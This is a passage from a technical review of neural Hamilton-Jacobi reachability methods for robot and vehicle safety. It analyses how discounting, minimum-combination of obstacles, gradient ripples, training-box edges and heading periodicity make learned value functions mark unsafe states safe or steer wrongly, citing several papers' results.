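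Discounting can only raise the exact value. Applying the discounted update to the true V gives (1 − γ)·l + γV, which is at least V because l is at least V. Further updates preserve this inequality, so they converge to a solution that is at least V. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, point out that the resulting safe set is invalid even without network error. After the first stage of training, their network for a double integrator marked too large a region as safe, and they had to search for counterexamples to shrink that region.

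The bias from discounting is not always visible. In a four-variable case study in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025), discounted and undiscounted training gave similar safe-set boundaries. That could happen if the discount factor γ was close to 1 or if unavoidable failures occurred within a few steps.

The usual way to limit the bias is to move γ towards 1. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) still uses the discounted equation and relies on this limit to connect its solution to the true value. However, a γ closer to 1 slows convergence. At γ = 0.99, halving an error can take 69 updates, which is also the number of steps before failure at which doomed states start to look safe.

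Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, measured how badly one-step updates can do on a humanoid robot. They learned the safety value of a fixed walking policy, so an unsafe state is one from which that policy later fell or hit an obstacle, even if another policy might have survived. Their baseline used the discounted equation and raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. Their method looks a random number of steps ahead, 100 on average, and uses the worst margin observed along the way. With probability δⁿ, where n is the number of steps, it also includes the network's value at the end.

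| Test | Unsafe states marked safe, one-step discounted | Unsafe states marked safe, multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.7% | 6.5% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60.5% | 6.1% |
| Real robot, flat ground | 45.2% | 20.3% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72.2% | 30.5% |

Chen and colleagues blame slow propagation, since a one-step update moves information about a failure back only one step. As evidence, they report that a one-step version of their method, which they describe as undiscounted, did about as badly as the baseline. But with δ at its usual 0.99, that version's formula reduces to the discounted equation with γ = 0.99, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of slow propagation from that of discounting.

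A version that looks two steps ahead on average is better evidence. Its discounting bias is almost the same as the one-step version's, since in the constant-margin example its exact solution marks doomed states as safe from 70 steps away instead of 69. Yet on flat ground it marked 31.9 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 47.4 per cent for the one-step version, and faster propagation probably accounts for most of that difference. The full method also has less discounting bias, since its exact solution in the example goes wrong only from 167 steps away.

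Another approach is to discount in a way that cannot change the value's sign. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* by multiplying each future margin by a factor that shrinks with time and then taking the smallest result. They develop the theory for reaching a target and note that it carries over to avoiding failure. In the example, the value becomes −γᵏ, which is negative however far away the failure is. Updates still converge to a single solution, and in their experiments the zero level sets agreed with Hamilton-Jacobi solutions.

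This removes the bias from the exact solution, but it leaves distant failures with values very close to zero. At γ = 0.9, a state 50 steps from unavoidable failure has a value of −0.005, so a tiny network error can make it false-safe. Over an infinite horizon with a bounded margin, every safe state has a value of exactly zero, and the network must distinguish zero from slightly negative numbers. The discounted value in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same weakness. It rewards safely reaching a base set, and the reward shrinks with each step taken to get there, though this doesn't change which states can safely reach the set.

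A finite horizon needs no discount, because all the other values can be computed one step at a time from the margin at τ = 0. Feng uses this in the method that splits the horizon into windows. The method trains a network on the window with the least time remaining, corrects its values with simulated runs, then freezes it and uses the frozen values as the starting point for the next window. The correction is needed because any error left in a frozen window would spread to all longer horizons. In Feng's test of flying a quadrotor through a gate, a reinforcement-learning baseline marked 67.67 per cent of states as safe although none of its runs succeeded.

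### Combining obstacles by taking the minimum

Large regions can also become false-safe when every value that goes into the calculation is exact. To avoid solving the equation again for each new layout, an engineer can solve it once for a single obstacle, place a copy of that solution at every obstacle and take the smallest value at each state. If V_k is the value for obstacle k alone, then

V ≤ min over k of V_k

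The minimum of the safety values for the individual obstacles is at least as high as the true value for all the obstacles together, because adding obstacles can only lower the margin along a trajectory. Jang and Xiao point out that the minimum is strictly higher wherever no single control signal avoids all the obstacles. If each obstacle is avoidable by itself, the minimum marks such a state as safe even though a collision is unavoidable.

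Suppose their car, whose tightest turning circle has a radius of 0.545, drives straight at the middle of a long row of touching disks, each with a radius of 0.25. If only the disk directly ahead existed, the car could avoid it by turning from a distance of 0.33. Each of the other disks would be easier to avoid on its own. But together the disks form a wall, and the car must start turning about 0.54 away to avoid it. For a long enough horizon, the minimum therefore marks a strip about 0.21 deep as safe for cars driving head-on at the middle of a disk, although they will all crash.

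The minimum of accurately interpolated single-disk values had its highest collision rate in Jang and Xiao's "dead ends", arcs of nearly touching disks too tight for the car to turn around in. The mislabelled volume was small. For a version with less accurate interpolation, the worst false-safe rate in five test settings was about 5 in 100,000, though up to 0.45 per cent of its runs collided. The one-second horizon limits the effect of these errors because the car travels only 0.6 in that time.

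A level shift that removes these few states also removes many safe ones. The table shows the share of the true safe set that remained after Jang and Xiao shifted the threshold far enough for each method to pass the same collision test.

| Setting | Full grid solution | Minimum of single-disk values |
|---|---|---|
| One disk | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Two disks | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Four disks | 96.8% | 95.0% |
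| Eight disks | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Dead ends | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Large area, 36 disks | 95.2% | 79.4% |
| Cluttered area, 40 disks | 93.9% | 77.4% |

The two methods agree for one disk, where there is nothing to combine, but with more disks the minimum loses far more of the safe set than the grid solution does. Some of that loss may come from steering, because the derived controller follows the gradient of the smallest single-disk value and ignores the other disks. Better interpolation cannot fix the loss or the steering, since both problems come from taking the minimum.

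The same inequality does make the minimum reliable for showing that a state is unsafe. If any single-obstacle value is zero or negative, the true value is too, so the state is certainly unsafe. Jang and Xiao note that the method's original proposal used the minimum to certify that a collision is unavoidable, then refined it locally with a learned correction.

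## When the gradient steers the wrong way

A network that labels every state correctly can still steer a vehicle into an obstacle, because a tiny error in the value can come with a large error in its gradient.

### How the slope sets the control

In most models of vehicles and robots, the control inputs enter the dynamics linearly:

dx/dt = f₀(x) + g₁(x)·u₁ + g₂(x)·u₂ + …

Here f₀ is the motion that does not depend on the control, and gⱼ is the change in motion per unit of input uⱼ. Each input contributes uⱼ·Cⱼ to the Hamiltonian, where Cⱼ = ∇V_θ · gⱼ(x). If every input has its own lower and upper limit, the best choice depends only on the sign of Cⱼ. It is the upper limit when Cⱼ is positive and the lower limit when Cⱼ is negative.

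Steering changes only the heading of the car that Jang and Xiao study, so its controller turns at the full 1.1 radians per second in whichever direction the learned value rises. The slopes in the two position variables can be badly wrong without affecting the control. Air3D is less forgiving because its coordinates are relative to the evader, whose turning changes all three of them. In the equations that Bansal and Tomlin use, the evader's control depends on the sign of

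x₂·p₁ − x₁·p₂ − p₃

where x₁ and x₂ give the pursuer's relative position, p₁ and p₂ are the slopes in those two variables, and p₃ is the slope in relative heading. An error in a position slope therefore counts for more when the vehicles are farther apart.

Some limits don't produce an all-or-nothing control. The quadrotor in Jang and Xiao's study can tilt by up to 10 degrees in any horizontal direction, so the best command points along a two-component slope, and a small slope error usually turns the command by a small angle. When each input has its own limit, a slope error has no effect until it changes a sign, and then that input is the exact opposite of what it should be.

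### A ripple one centimetre high

Consider the braking problem with a maximum deceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a horizon of ten seconds. As long as enough time remains to stop, the true value is V = x − v²/2. Suppose the network has learned

V_θ = x − v²/2 + 0.01·sin(200v)

This value is never wrong by more than one centimetre, so a false-safe state can only lie where V is between −0.01 and 0. Its root-mean-square error is 0.007, below the 0.010 that the original DeepReach network had against a grid solution on Air3D.

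The true slope with respect to speed is −v, while the learned one is −v + 2·cos(200v). The error can be as large as 2, the height of the ripple multiplied by its frequency. Above 2 metres per second, the learned slope is still negative, so the controller brakes as it should. Below that speed, the learned slope is positive in narrow bands, where the controller accelerates.

Suppose the vehicle starts 10 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second, where the true value is 5.5 and the state is comfortably safe. It brakes for about one second, covers 2.5 metres and slows to 1.98 metres per second, where the ripple has a crest. The controller brakes just above this speed and accelerates just below it, so it switches rapidly between the two and the speed stays there. The vehicle covers the remaining 7.5 metres in 3.8 seconds and hits the wall at almost 2 metres per second.

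Starting the derived controller 20 metres from the wall instead of 10 only delays the collision by about five seconds. The vehicle still slows to 1.98 metres per second and holds that speed until it hits the wall or the horizon ends. A smaller ripple would reduce the impact speed, since the vehicle settles at roughly the speed at which the true slope matches the largest slope error. With a ripple of half a millimetre at the same frequency, it would hit the wall at about 0.1 metres per second.

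Whether training would remove such a ripple depends on the loss. At the crest the learned slope is zero, so H = −v and the residual r is −1.98. Above 2 metres per second r is −2·cos(200v), which has an average size of about 1.3. DeepReach's loss would penalise the ripple heavily. A loss that only compares values with labels from a grid or simulated runs would barely penalise it, and a researcher who checks the finished network by its mean squared error would hardly notice it.

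### How much margin a wrong slope can cost

A bound on the damage follows from tracking the true value along a run. Suppose first that there is no disturbance and that V is differentiable along the trajectory. Let û be the control that the learned gradient selects and u* the one that the true gradient would select. Under û, the true value changes at the rate

dV/ds = ∇V · f(x, û) − ∂V/∂τ

Under u* the rate would be H(x, ∇V) − ∂V/∂τ, which the variational inequality keeps at zero or above. The true value can therefore fall no faster than

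∇V · [f(x, u*) − f(x, û)]

Because û maximises ∇V_θ · f, the same expression with ∇V_θ in place of ∇V is zero or negative. Subtracting it can only make the result larger, so

∇V · [f(x, u*) − f(x, û)] ≤ (∇V − ∇V_θ) · [f(x, u*) − f(x, û)] ≤ |∇V − ∇V_θ| · D(x)

D(x) is the spread of available velocities, meaning the largest difference between two rates of change of the state that the control can produce at x. The margin l is never below V. If J is the smallest margin on the run, adding up the losses gives

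V(x, τ) − J ≤ ∫ |∇V − ∇V_θ| · D ds, taken along the trajectory

A run from a safe state therefore avoids collision if this integral is smaller than the true value at the start. This also holds under any disturbance if the control and the disturbance enter the dynamics as separate terms, because the worst disturbance for V then does not depend on the control.

In the ripple example, D is 2 because the acceleration can range from −1 to +1. The slope error at the crest is 1.98, so the bound allows the true value to fall by up to 3.96 metres per second. It actually falls at half that rate, 1.98 metres per second, because the controller brakes half the time.

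The bound can be much looser than that. An input with the correct sign loses no value, however inaccurate the slope. The earlier network that learned too weak a braking deceleration had speed slopes 20 per cent too steep, yet it would brake perfectly. If an input has the wrong sign, the true value falls at a rate equal to the magnitude of the true Cⱼ times the input's range. Signs flip most easily where the true Cⱼ is close to zero, which is also where a flip reduces the value most slowly. Accelerating instead of braking reduces the value by 0.2 metres each second when the speed is 0.1 metres per second. At 20 metres per second it would reduce the value by 40 metres each second, but only a slope error of more than 20 could cause that mistake. Weak slopes become dangerous mainly when the wrong control persists, as it does on the crest.

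A controller can also steer safely without accurate slopes. By the comparison argument, if V_θ is a subsolution, the controller derived from it avoids collision from every state marked safe, even if ∇V_θ is far from ∇V. The rippled function is not a subsolution because its residual is negative at the crest.

### Ties between two manoeuvres

The margin-loss bound does not cover the creases of V, where ∇V does not exist. Creases often occur where two manoeuvres are equally good. For example, when a car can avoid an obstacle by turning either way, V has a valley at the straight-ahead heading. On each side of the valley, the gradient points away from the obstacle.

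A smooth network rounds the valley, so its slope passes through zero at the bottom. The rounding alone does little harm, because although the slope error near the bottom is large, the sign is still right on both sides, and a car even slightly off-centre turns the correct way. At the exact bottom, the outcome depends on how the code handles a zero slope. If the sign function returns zero, the car goes straight on. Feng instead assigns the lower limit, which here means a hard turn and works just as well.

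Slopes near a rounded bottom are weak, so a small ripple can reverse them and create a false crest that holds the car on its heading. Suppose Jang and Xiao's car is 0.70 from the centre of a disk of radius 0.25 and heading straight for it at a speed of 0.6. The tip of the unsafe arch is 0.58 from the centre, so the car reaches it in 0.2 seconds. If the controller delays the turn any longer than that, neither a left nor a right turn can save the car.

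Averaging two good manoeuvres can also remove the steering. In an example from Jang and Xiao, one function rises with heading at a rate a and another falls at the same rate. Each selects a hard turn, which adds 1.1a to its residual. Their average does not depend on heading, so it selects no turn, loses the 1.1a and can have a negative residual even though both originals had positive ones. Jang and Xiao therefore give their network four outputs and use the largest, which preserves a sharp crease where one manoeuvre takes over from another. This version missed 0.89 per cent of the safe states, compared with 1.54 per cent for a version with one output. The sharper creases are probably not the reason, because in the finished network, taking the largest of the four outputs added only 0.03 per cent of grid cells to the safe set of the best single output.

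Some ties cover whole regions. When a vehicle is backing away from a wall, the smallest margin on its trajectory is the present one, so V = x and the slope of V with respect to speed is exactly zero. Any control works there until the vehicle is moving towards the wall again. But such regions can spoil the training of the separate control network that Feng's method uses as its controller. In a version of the method that also checks for collisions between time steps, the two control limits often tie exactly, and always choosing the lower one would bias the network. Feng breaks these ties by comparing the learned values of the next states, and gives less weight to training examples in which the better control is unclear.

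A bang-bang controller chatters at a genuine crest. On the centre line of a narrow gate, for example, a quadrotor should hold its course, and the controller does this by alternating between maximum and minimum thrust. Feng offers a variant with a third, middle setting to reduce the chattering.

### Sine units, ripples and finite steps

In 2020 Bansal and Tomlin trained each type of network from five random starts on Air3D and found sine units far more accurate than three alternatives. With rectified linear units, the slope −v in the braking problem would become a staircase. Nearly every step would have the right sign, so the controller could still brake correctly, but the equation contains the slope, so the staircase would leave a residual almost everywhere. The comparison is therefore good evidence that sine networks solve the equation better with this kind of training, but it does not show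 which network steers better, because it measured errors in values and labels, not collisions.

In September 2026 Feng reported a drawback of sine units. In Feng's test, a quadrotor with 13 state variables must fly through a one-metre-square gate in an infinite wall while staying within limits on its velocity and rotation. The edges of the gate and these limits give the safe set sharp corners. A DeepReach network trained with extra labels from simulated control showed what Feng calls "severe rippling artifacts" in a slice of its value function near the gate.

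The DeepReach network's controller succeeded from 0.63 per cent of random starting states, while Feng's succeeded from 4.82 per cent. Both rates are low because gravity forces most random states past the limit on vertical speed. Feng's version of the problem has no disturbance, so every successful run proves its starting state safe. At least 4.8 per cent of the states were therefore safe, and the DeepReach controller failed from at least about 87 per cent of those. The network also mislabelled many safe states as unsafe, since it marked only 2.06 per cent of all states safe. Ripples are a plausible cause of both the failures and the wrong labels, but the two methods also differ in their loss, their division of the horizon and the size of their networks, so the test does not isolate the effect of sine units.

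Feng's method compares learned values instead of using slopes. For each input, it simulates one time step at the input's upper limit and one at its lower limit, then chooses the limit that leads to the higher learned value. This allows the use of rectified linear units and averages out short ripples. In the braking example with a step of 0.05 seconds, the two resulting speeds are v + 0.05 and v − 0.05, and their true values differ by about 0.1v. The ripple can change this difference by at most 0.02, so the choice is correct at all speeds above 0.2 metres per second, whereas the gradient was reliable only above 2.

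A very short step loses this advantage. At 0.005 seconds the true difference shrinks to 0.01v, while the ripple can still contribute 0.017, so the choice can be wrong at speeds of up to 1.7 metres per second. Feng gives the same warning in general terms. In Feng's tests of seven step lengths on the problem of two cars passing a stranded vehicle, the success rate was 82 per cent with steps of 0.025 seconds, between 93 and 99.99 per cent with steps from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds, and 79 per cent at 0.3 seconds. Errors in the value may explain the poor result at 0.025 seconds, but so may the larger number of steps, because errors can build up from one step to the next.

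### Filters that use the size of the slope

Some safety filters do not switch abruptly to the derived controller. They choose the control closest to the ordinary controller's, subject to a limit on how fast the learned value may fall:

∇V_θ · f(x, u, d) − ∂V_θ/∂τ ≥ −γ·V_θ

where γ is a positive constant and the condition must hold for the worst disturbance. The filter intervenes gently while V_θ is large and more firmly as it approaches zero. It needs the size of the slope as well as the sign. At the crest of the ripple, for instance, the slope in speed is zero, so the control drops out of the condition and leaves −1.98 ≥ −γ·V_θ. With γ = 1, no control can satisfy this once the learned value is below 1.98. With the true slope, full braking satisfies it at every safe state.

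*From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter of this type on a simulated drone with four state variables, which flew between buildings in unknown wind. Each of 50 flights had ten successive goals. When the filter used values from grid solutions, 2 per cent of the flights ended in a safety violation, and when it used values from a DeepReach network, 34 per cent did. Tonkens and colleagues blame inaccuracies in the learned value and note that many of the violations happened outside the windy areas.

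The comparison is not quite even. The network took the wind's rate of change as an input, whereas the grid version rounded that rate up to choose from five stored solutions, which made it more cautious. The comparison also cannot show whether wrong labels or wrong gradients caused the extra failures. Comparing the network's gradients with the grid solution's along the failed flights could have shown which.

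Slopes also matter when a planner uses the learned value as a constraint. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm with 14 state variables carry a heavy load around an obstacle. At every time step, the planner searched for a short sequence of controls that ended in a state with a learned value of at least 0.05. Across five planning horizons, 83 of 500 runs failed. In 72 of those, the planner stopped meeting the value constraint before the collision, while the arm was still in the region that the network marked safe.

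The paper explains that a sine network fitted to a function with creases can vary rapidly, which makes it hard for a gradient-based planner to find a solution. Raising the required value could make matters worse, because it made the planning problem harder and the solver less stable. This is weak evidence that gradients cause failures of their own, because no reference solution exists for the arm and the planning problem would be difficult even with an exact value function.

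### Correct labels and failed runs

Jang and Xiao provide the clearest evidence that labels and controllers fail separately. The table compares their single-scene DeepReach networks for the car after three amounts of training. It includes two scenes from each of four settings. The safe-set figures cover only the six scenes with disks.

| Training time per scene | Scenes with false-safe states | True safe set marked safe | Same, after level shift | Collisions in the worst setting |
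|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 7 of 8 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 0.4% |
| 9.7 minutes | 0 of 8 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| 48 minutes | 0 of 8 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.7% |

As training time increased from 10 to 48 minutes, the labels improved, but the collision rate in the worst setting rose from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent. A likely reason is that the better network marks states safe right up to the true boundary, so more runs begin with almost no margin. The grid solution's controller occasionally collides for the same reason. The level shift removed only 0.5 per cent of the true safe set in the disk scenes after the longest training, which fits this explanation. It would have removed far more if most failures had begun deep inside the safe set.

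These rates are based on few collisions. With the 2,000 starting states per scene that Jang and Xiao normally use, 0.7 per cent is about 28 collisions in 4,000 runs, and some of those runs may have begun in unsafe states within the tolerance. The evidence is smaller but clearer for the single network that Jang and Xiao trained for all obstacle layouts. In scenes with eight disks, 2 of its 48,000 runs collided, and both began in states that the grid marked safe.

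The quadrotor model has ten state variables, too many for a grid, so Jang and Xiao built a reference by searching for successful controls. From each state, they simulated 1,024 random control sequences and three simple rules for one second. If any of them avoided every obstacle, they added the state to the reference safe set. The model has no disturbance, so every state in that set is truly safe. Some states outside it may also be safe, because the search can miss a control sequence that works.

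In rooms 24 metres on each side, with 41 to 59 spherical obstacles, at most 0.7 per cent of DeepReach's safe labels were wrong. The other states it marked safe were all in the reference set, meaning that a random sequence or a simple rule had found a way to survive from them. Yet DeepReach's own controller collided in 13.2 per cent of runs from states marked safe. Even if every wrongly labelled state led to a collision, about 12.5 of those 13.2 percentage points would remain, so roughly 95 per cent of the collisions were policy failures.

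Insufficient training probably explains much of this. The large rooms cover 8.6 times the area of the small ones, but their networks got the same amount of training. In the small rooms, DeepReach's collision rates were only 0.10 and 0.29 per cent. Still, the large-room results show that training can be enough for nearly perfect labels but far too little for reliable slopes.

Using a level shift to correct bad steering can discard many states that were correctly labelled safe. After the shift, DeepReach marked only 4 per cent of states safe in the large rooms, compared with 78 per cent for Jang and Xiao's own network. Before the shift, DeepReach's gradient was unreliable, but fewer than one in a hundred of its safe labels were wrong. A different controller could have kept nearly all of the original safe set.

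### Late intervention in filter tests

Givens and colleagues tested the filters from truly safe states, with 400 starts for each trained copy. The evader flew straight until the filter intervened. They used both direct pursuit, in which the pursuer always turned towards the evader, and a learned pursuer that followed the gradient of a fixed DeepReach network, the same one for every filter. The figures are the share of runs that ended in a collision.

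| Filter | Air3D, direct pursuit | Air3D, learned pursuer | Air6D, direct pursuit | Air6D, learned pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 21.5% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepReach | 4.6% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| MADR | 9.0% | 17.2% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| ConDR | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| ConDR-MADR | 7.7% | 15.3% | 4.3% | 11.8% |

Late intervention is the natural explanation for the Air3D results. Under direct pursuit, the four networks rank in the same order by collisions as by false-safe states, with ConDR having the fewest of both and MADR the most.

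DeepReach marked only 0.22 per cent of unsafe states as safe, but its filter let through about a quarter of the collisions that occurred without a filter. This explanation is consistent with both figures because a run enters the unsafe set through its boundary, where the false-safe states lie. A layer of these states can cover a large part of the boundary while taking up very little volume.

Even with an exact value function, a filter can trigger late because it checks the value only once per time step. The two vehicles can approach each other at up to 1.5 metres per second, so with a step of 0.01 seconds they could come 1.5 centimetres closer between checks. ConDR's safety margin of 0.02 leaves some room for this delay.

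Givens and colleagues also raised the threshold at which the filters intervene. On Air3D, DeepReach and MADR had no collisions once the threshold was 0.03 or higher, but they intervened 60 to 80 per cent more often than ConDR did with a threshold of zero (in about 9 to 10 per cent of time steps instead of 5.5). Earlier intervention would not have helped a controller that persistently steered the wrong way, like the one on the ripple's crest or the one from the collapsed version of ConDR, so the baselines' slopes must have been reasonably good in the states these runs visited.

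The experiment does not rule out smaller steering errors. By the margin-loss bound, a controller that loses 0.02 of value through wrong turns will crash if it takes over at a true value of 0.01 but survive if it takes over at 0.03. A higher threshold compensates for both the late start and the value lost through steering, so the experiment shows only that a threshold of 0.03 was high enough to cover the two combined.

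There are signs that steering contributed to the collisions. DeepReach had more than three times as many collisions as the version of ConDR with all three loss terms but no safety margin, even though their false-safe rates were almost the same. DeepReach also marked more safe states as unsafe, so there is no obvious reason for it to have intervened later. Either its false-safe states lay where more of the runs crossed the boundary, or its slopes were worse.

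The grid solution could help separate the two explanations in each run. If the run ends in a collision even though the true value was still positive when the derived controller took over, the filter intervened in time and the controller must have wasted the remaining margin. If the true value was already zero or negative, the filter intervened too late to guarantee safety, although a good controller might still have escaped an imperfect pursuer.

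From Air3D to Air6D, ConDR's false-safe rate falls slightly, but its collision rate rises from zero to 2.1 per cent under direct pursuit and from 0.4 to 7.8 per cent against the learned pursuer. With labels this accurate, the collisions on Air6D are more likely to come from wrong steering by the six-variable network than from late intervention, unless the vehicles flew outside the region on which the network was trained.

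## States outside or at the edge of the sampled region

DeepReach trains its network to satisfy the reachability equation only at sampled points, which come from a box of states and a range of horizons. If the network also takes obstacles as inputs, their sizes and positions are sampled from a range too. Outside these ranges the network still returns a value, but no training loss was computed there, so the value can have the wrong sign and label an unsafe state safe or a safe state unsafe. Errors can also arise inside the box, because the correct value at a state depends on every state the vehicle can reach within the horizon, and some of those may lie outside the box.

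### Why the equation leaves values near an edge open

Suppose a vehicle moves to the right at 0.6 metres per second and can neither steer nor stop. Training covers positions from 0 to 1 metre and horizons up to one second. An obstacle begins at 1.2 metres, so l = 1.2 − x and the true value is

V = 1.2 − x − 0.6τ

With one second remaining, every vehicle at 0.6 metres or beyond will hit the obstacle. But another function also satisfies the equation throughout the box:

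W = max(1.2 − x − 0.6τ, 0.2)

W equals l at τ = 0, never exceeds l inside the box, and has zero residual on both sides of its bend. It marks the whole box as safe, including the 40 per cent of positions from which a collision is certain.

Wherever V is below the margin l, the equation reduces to 0.6 ∂V/∂x = ∂V/∂τ, and any function of x + 0.6τ, the vehicle's position at the end of the horizon, satisfies it. The margin at τ = 0 determines this function for end positions inside the box, but for those outside, the loss does not penalize any function that stays below the margin.

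When a smooth network rounded the false crest at the notched wall, it left a strip of negative residual. But rounding the bend in W leaves no residual, so extra samples inside the box cannot reveal the error. ConDR's one-sided loss cannot reveal it either, because with its safety margin of 0.02, the function W − 0.02τ has zero loss and is still at least 0.18 everywhere.

The δτ bound on excess values is also unsupported for trajectories that leave the sampled box. Its proof sums residuals along a trajectory, so the residual has to be small everywhere the trajectory goes, including outside the box. Givens and colleagues estimated δ only inside the sampled box and horizon.

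Grid solvers need a boundary rule for the same reason. The node at x = 1 has no neighbour to its right, so the solver must assume a value there. If it copies the last node's value outwards, the slope at the edge is zero, the value there stays at 0.2 and the grid converges to W. If it extends the line through the last two nodes, it gets the true value, but only because the true value function is linear here. With the margin capped at 0.1, l would be flat inside the box, and both rules would give +0.1 everywhere.

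Errors at the edge of the sampled box do little harm to the labels if the box contains the whole unsafe tube, as Bansal and colleagues advise for grids. In that case, without disturbance, a vehicle that can leave the box before any collision has escaped, so a positive value at the edge gives the correct label even if it is too high. A value that is too low at the edge can still make safe states look unsafe. Edge errors produce false-safe states when the tube extends beyond the box, for example because of a second obstacle or a wall just outside.

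The usual remedy is to pad the training region. A car that drives at 0.6 metres per second for one second can travel at most 0.6 metres, so an engineer who needs values for positions between −1 and 1 should train on positions between −1.6 and 1.6. The network's full-horizon values in the padding remain unreliable, and a filter should not use them. For one car, the padding multiplies the area by 2.56. Three cars have six position variables, so the volume grows by a factor of about 17 and only 6 per cent of uniform samples land in the region of interest. Vehicles that can accelerate need more padding. If the braking vehicle instead accelerated from 20 metres per second for five seconds, it would cover 200 metres and reach 60 metres per second.

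Jang and Xiao avoid padding in position because their network has no position inputs. It takes only the obstacles near the car, as seen from the car, so there is no map edge for the car to cross. They cap the margin at 0.2, so only obstacles within 0.8 of the car can matter.

Lin and Bansal (2024), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, found an edge effect in a network trained for a rocket with six state variables. The rocket has to reach a landing zone, so its tube contains the states from which it can do so. Retraining the network on the outcomes of simulated runs raised the verified volume from 33.4 to 36.6 per cent of the box. Much of the gain came from one corner, where trajectories leave the sampled region through its lower edge. Lin and Bansal say that grid methods also have trouble with trajectories that leave the region. The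 controller derived from the network still worked well in that corner because the values were in the right order, even though their levels were wrong. The error therefore left usable states out of the verified volume. The paper has no grid solution for comparison, so it doesn't show whether edges also caused false claims of safety.

### Beyond the box and beyond the horizon

In the later version of DeepReach, V_θ = l + τ · O_θ, the margin l stays correct outside the box, so any error comes from the output O_θ. A sine network's output is a weighted sum of units that each lie between −1 and +1, so it stays within fixed limits however far the state moves. The correct output may have no such limits. In the braking problem with a five-second horizon, the correct output is −5 at 20 metres per second and −20 at 40. If training stopped at 20 metres per second and the network's output stays near −5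 at higher speeds, a vehicle 60 metres from the wall at 40 metres per second gets a value of +35, although it needs 100 metres to stop.

Comparisons of DeepReach networks with grid solutions generally stay inside the training box, so they provide little direct evidence about states outside it. The nearest test is Jang and Xiao's comparison, which includes a network whose inputs are map coordinates and raw disk positions and sizes. On maps with 6.5 times the training area, this network kept only 66 per cent of the true safe set after a level shift, compared with 95 per cent for the grid solution. Measuring its inputs from the car's position raised this to 74 per cent, so moving outside the trained coordinate range explains part of the loss. The network also received only six of the 36 disks as input, which may explain much of the rest.

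Leaving the training range did not always cause false-safe states. Jang and Xiao also tested scenes with a single disk that was larger than any in training or centred outside the training area. In these scenes, neither their own network nor the one with map coordinates produced false-safe states beyond the grid tolerance. These were easy tests, since a single disk leaves plenty of room to escape.

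The horizon is also an input to the network. The true value never rises as the horizon grows, but nothing prevents the learned value from rising at horizons longer than those used in training. Givens and colleagues, Lin and Bansal, and Jang and Xiao all compare their networks with the grid at trained horizons, so their results give no error rate for longer ones.

A filter can also rely on safety labels beyond their time horizon without querying the network there. Suppose a filter continuously checks the exact one-second value for the braking problem. At 20 metres per second this value is x − 16, so the filter doesn't brake until the vehicle is 16 metres from the wall. Stopping takes 25 metres, so the vehicle hits the wall at 12 metres per second. Every label was correct for the next second, but the filter relied on it for longer than that.

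### The seam in an angle

Headings of −π and π are the same direction, but a network that takes the heading as a plain number receives −π and π as opposite ends of a range. Nothing in the loss makes the network's outputs at the two ends agree. Trajectories also cross this boundary. Jang and Xiao's car turns at up to 1.1 radians per second, so within one second it can cross the boundary from 35 per cent of all headings. A grid solver can join the two ends by treating the last node and the first as neighbours. For a network, the usual fix is to supply the sine and cosine of the heading, each of which has the same value at −π and π.

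Lin and Bansal trained two networks for a car with the same speed and turning rate. They deliberately stopped training the first after 8,000 epochs, which took less than 30 minutes, and compared it with a level-set solution on 101 × 101 × 101 nodes. At two of the three headings they plotted, the learned boundary was almost right. At the third, the learned unsafe set was smaller than the true one, so the network had marked unsafe states as safe. The violations clustered near a heading of π.

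The obstacle is a disk, so the true unsafe set has the same shape at every heading and only rotates. The clustering must therefore come from the network or its training, yet the method applied one shift of 0.3728 at all headings. Moving the car changes the true value by at most the distance moved, so wherever the network was accurate, the shift pushed the boundary out by at least 0.37 metres. The area of unsafe positions for one heading therefore grew from about 0.30 to at least 1.5 square metres, by the area formula for a convex shape with a fixed-width border.

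Lin and Bansal recovered 35 per cent more volume by using a separate shift for each of ten groups of states, but forming the groups required a million simulated runs and an hour of extra training, which was longer than the original training.

The other reachability network trained for 100,000 epochs and took the periodicity of the heading into account. Its shift was only −0.0016. Of a million random states accepted as safe after the shift, 32 led to a collision under its controller, so at most 32 were unsafe. Training length and periodicity changed together, so the comparison does not show which of them removed the errors near π. Training one network for 8,000 epochs with periodicity and another for 100,000 without it would separate their effects.

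### Gaps between samples

A sampled box can still contain regions that training hardly visits. Givens and colleagues used about 65,000 random points per iteration for every system, although the systems ranged from three to thirteen state variables. The table gives the number of these points expected to land in a region that covers one fifth of each variable's range, assuming the variables are uniform and independent. The number is only approximate for the quadrotor, because the four variables that describe its orientation depend on each other.

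| System | State variables | Samples per iteration | Samples in the whole training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 3 | 524 | 7.9 million |
| Air6D | 6 | 4 | 63,000 |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 0.03 | 2,000 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.00005 | 6 |

Those six samples are also spread over all the horizons. A network interpolates between samples, so sparse sampling is dangerous only where the value departs from the pattern around it, for example at a gap between obstacles that is slightly too narrow to pass through.

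Random testing is also likely to miss this region. If Givens and colleagues draw 200,000 uniform test points for the quadrotor, the chance that any of them lands there is about 1 in 6,000.

### A check on the trained ranges

Jang and Xiao's network accepts at most six disks. When more than six are nearby, their method replaces pairs of disks with a larger disk that covers both. This lowers the margin, so the exact value can only become more conservative. But the larger disk can have a radius above 0.5, the largest in training.

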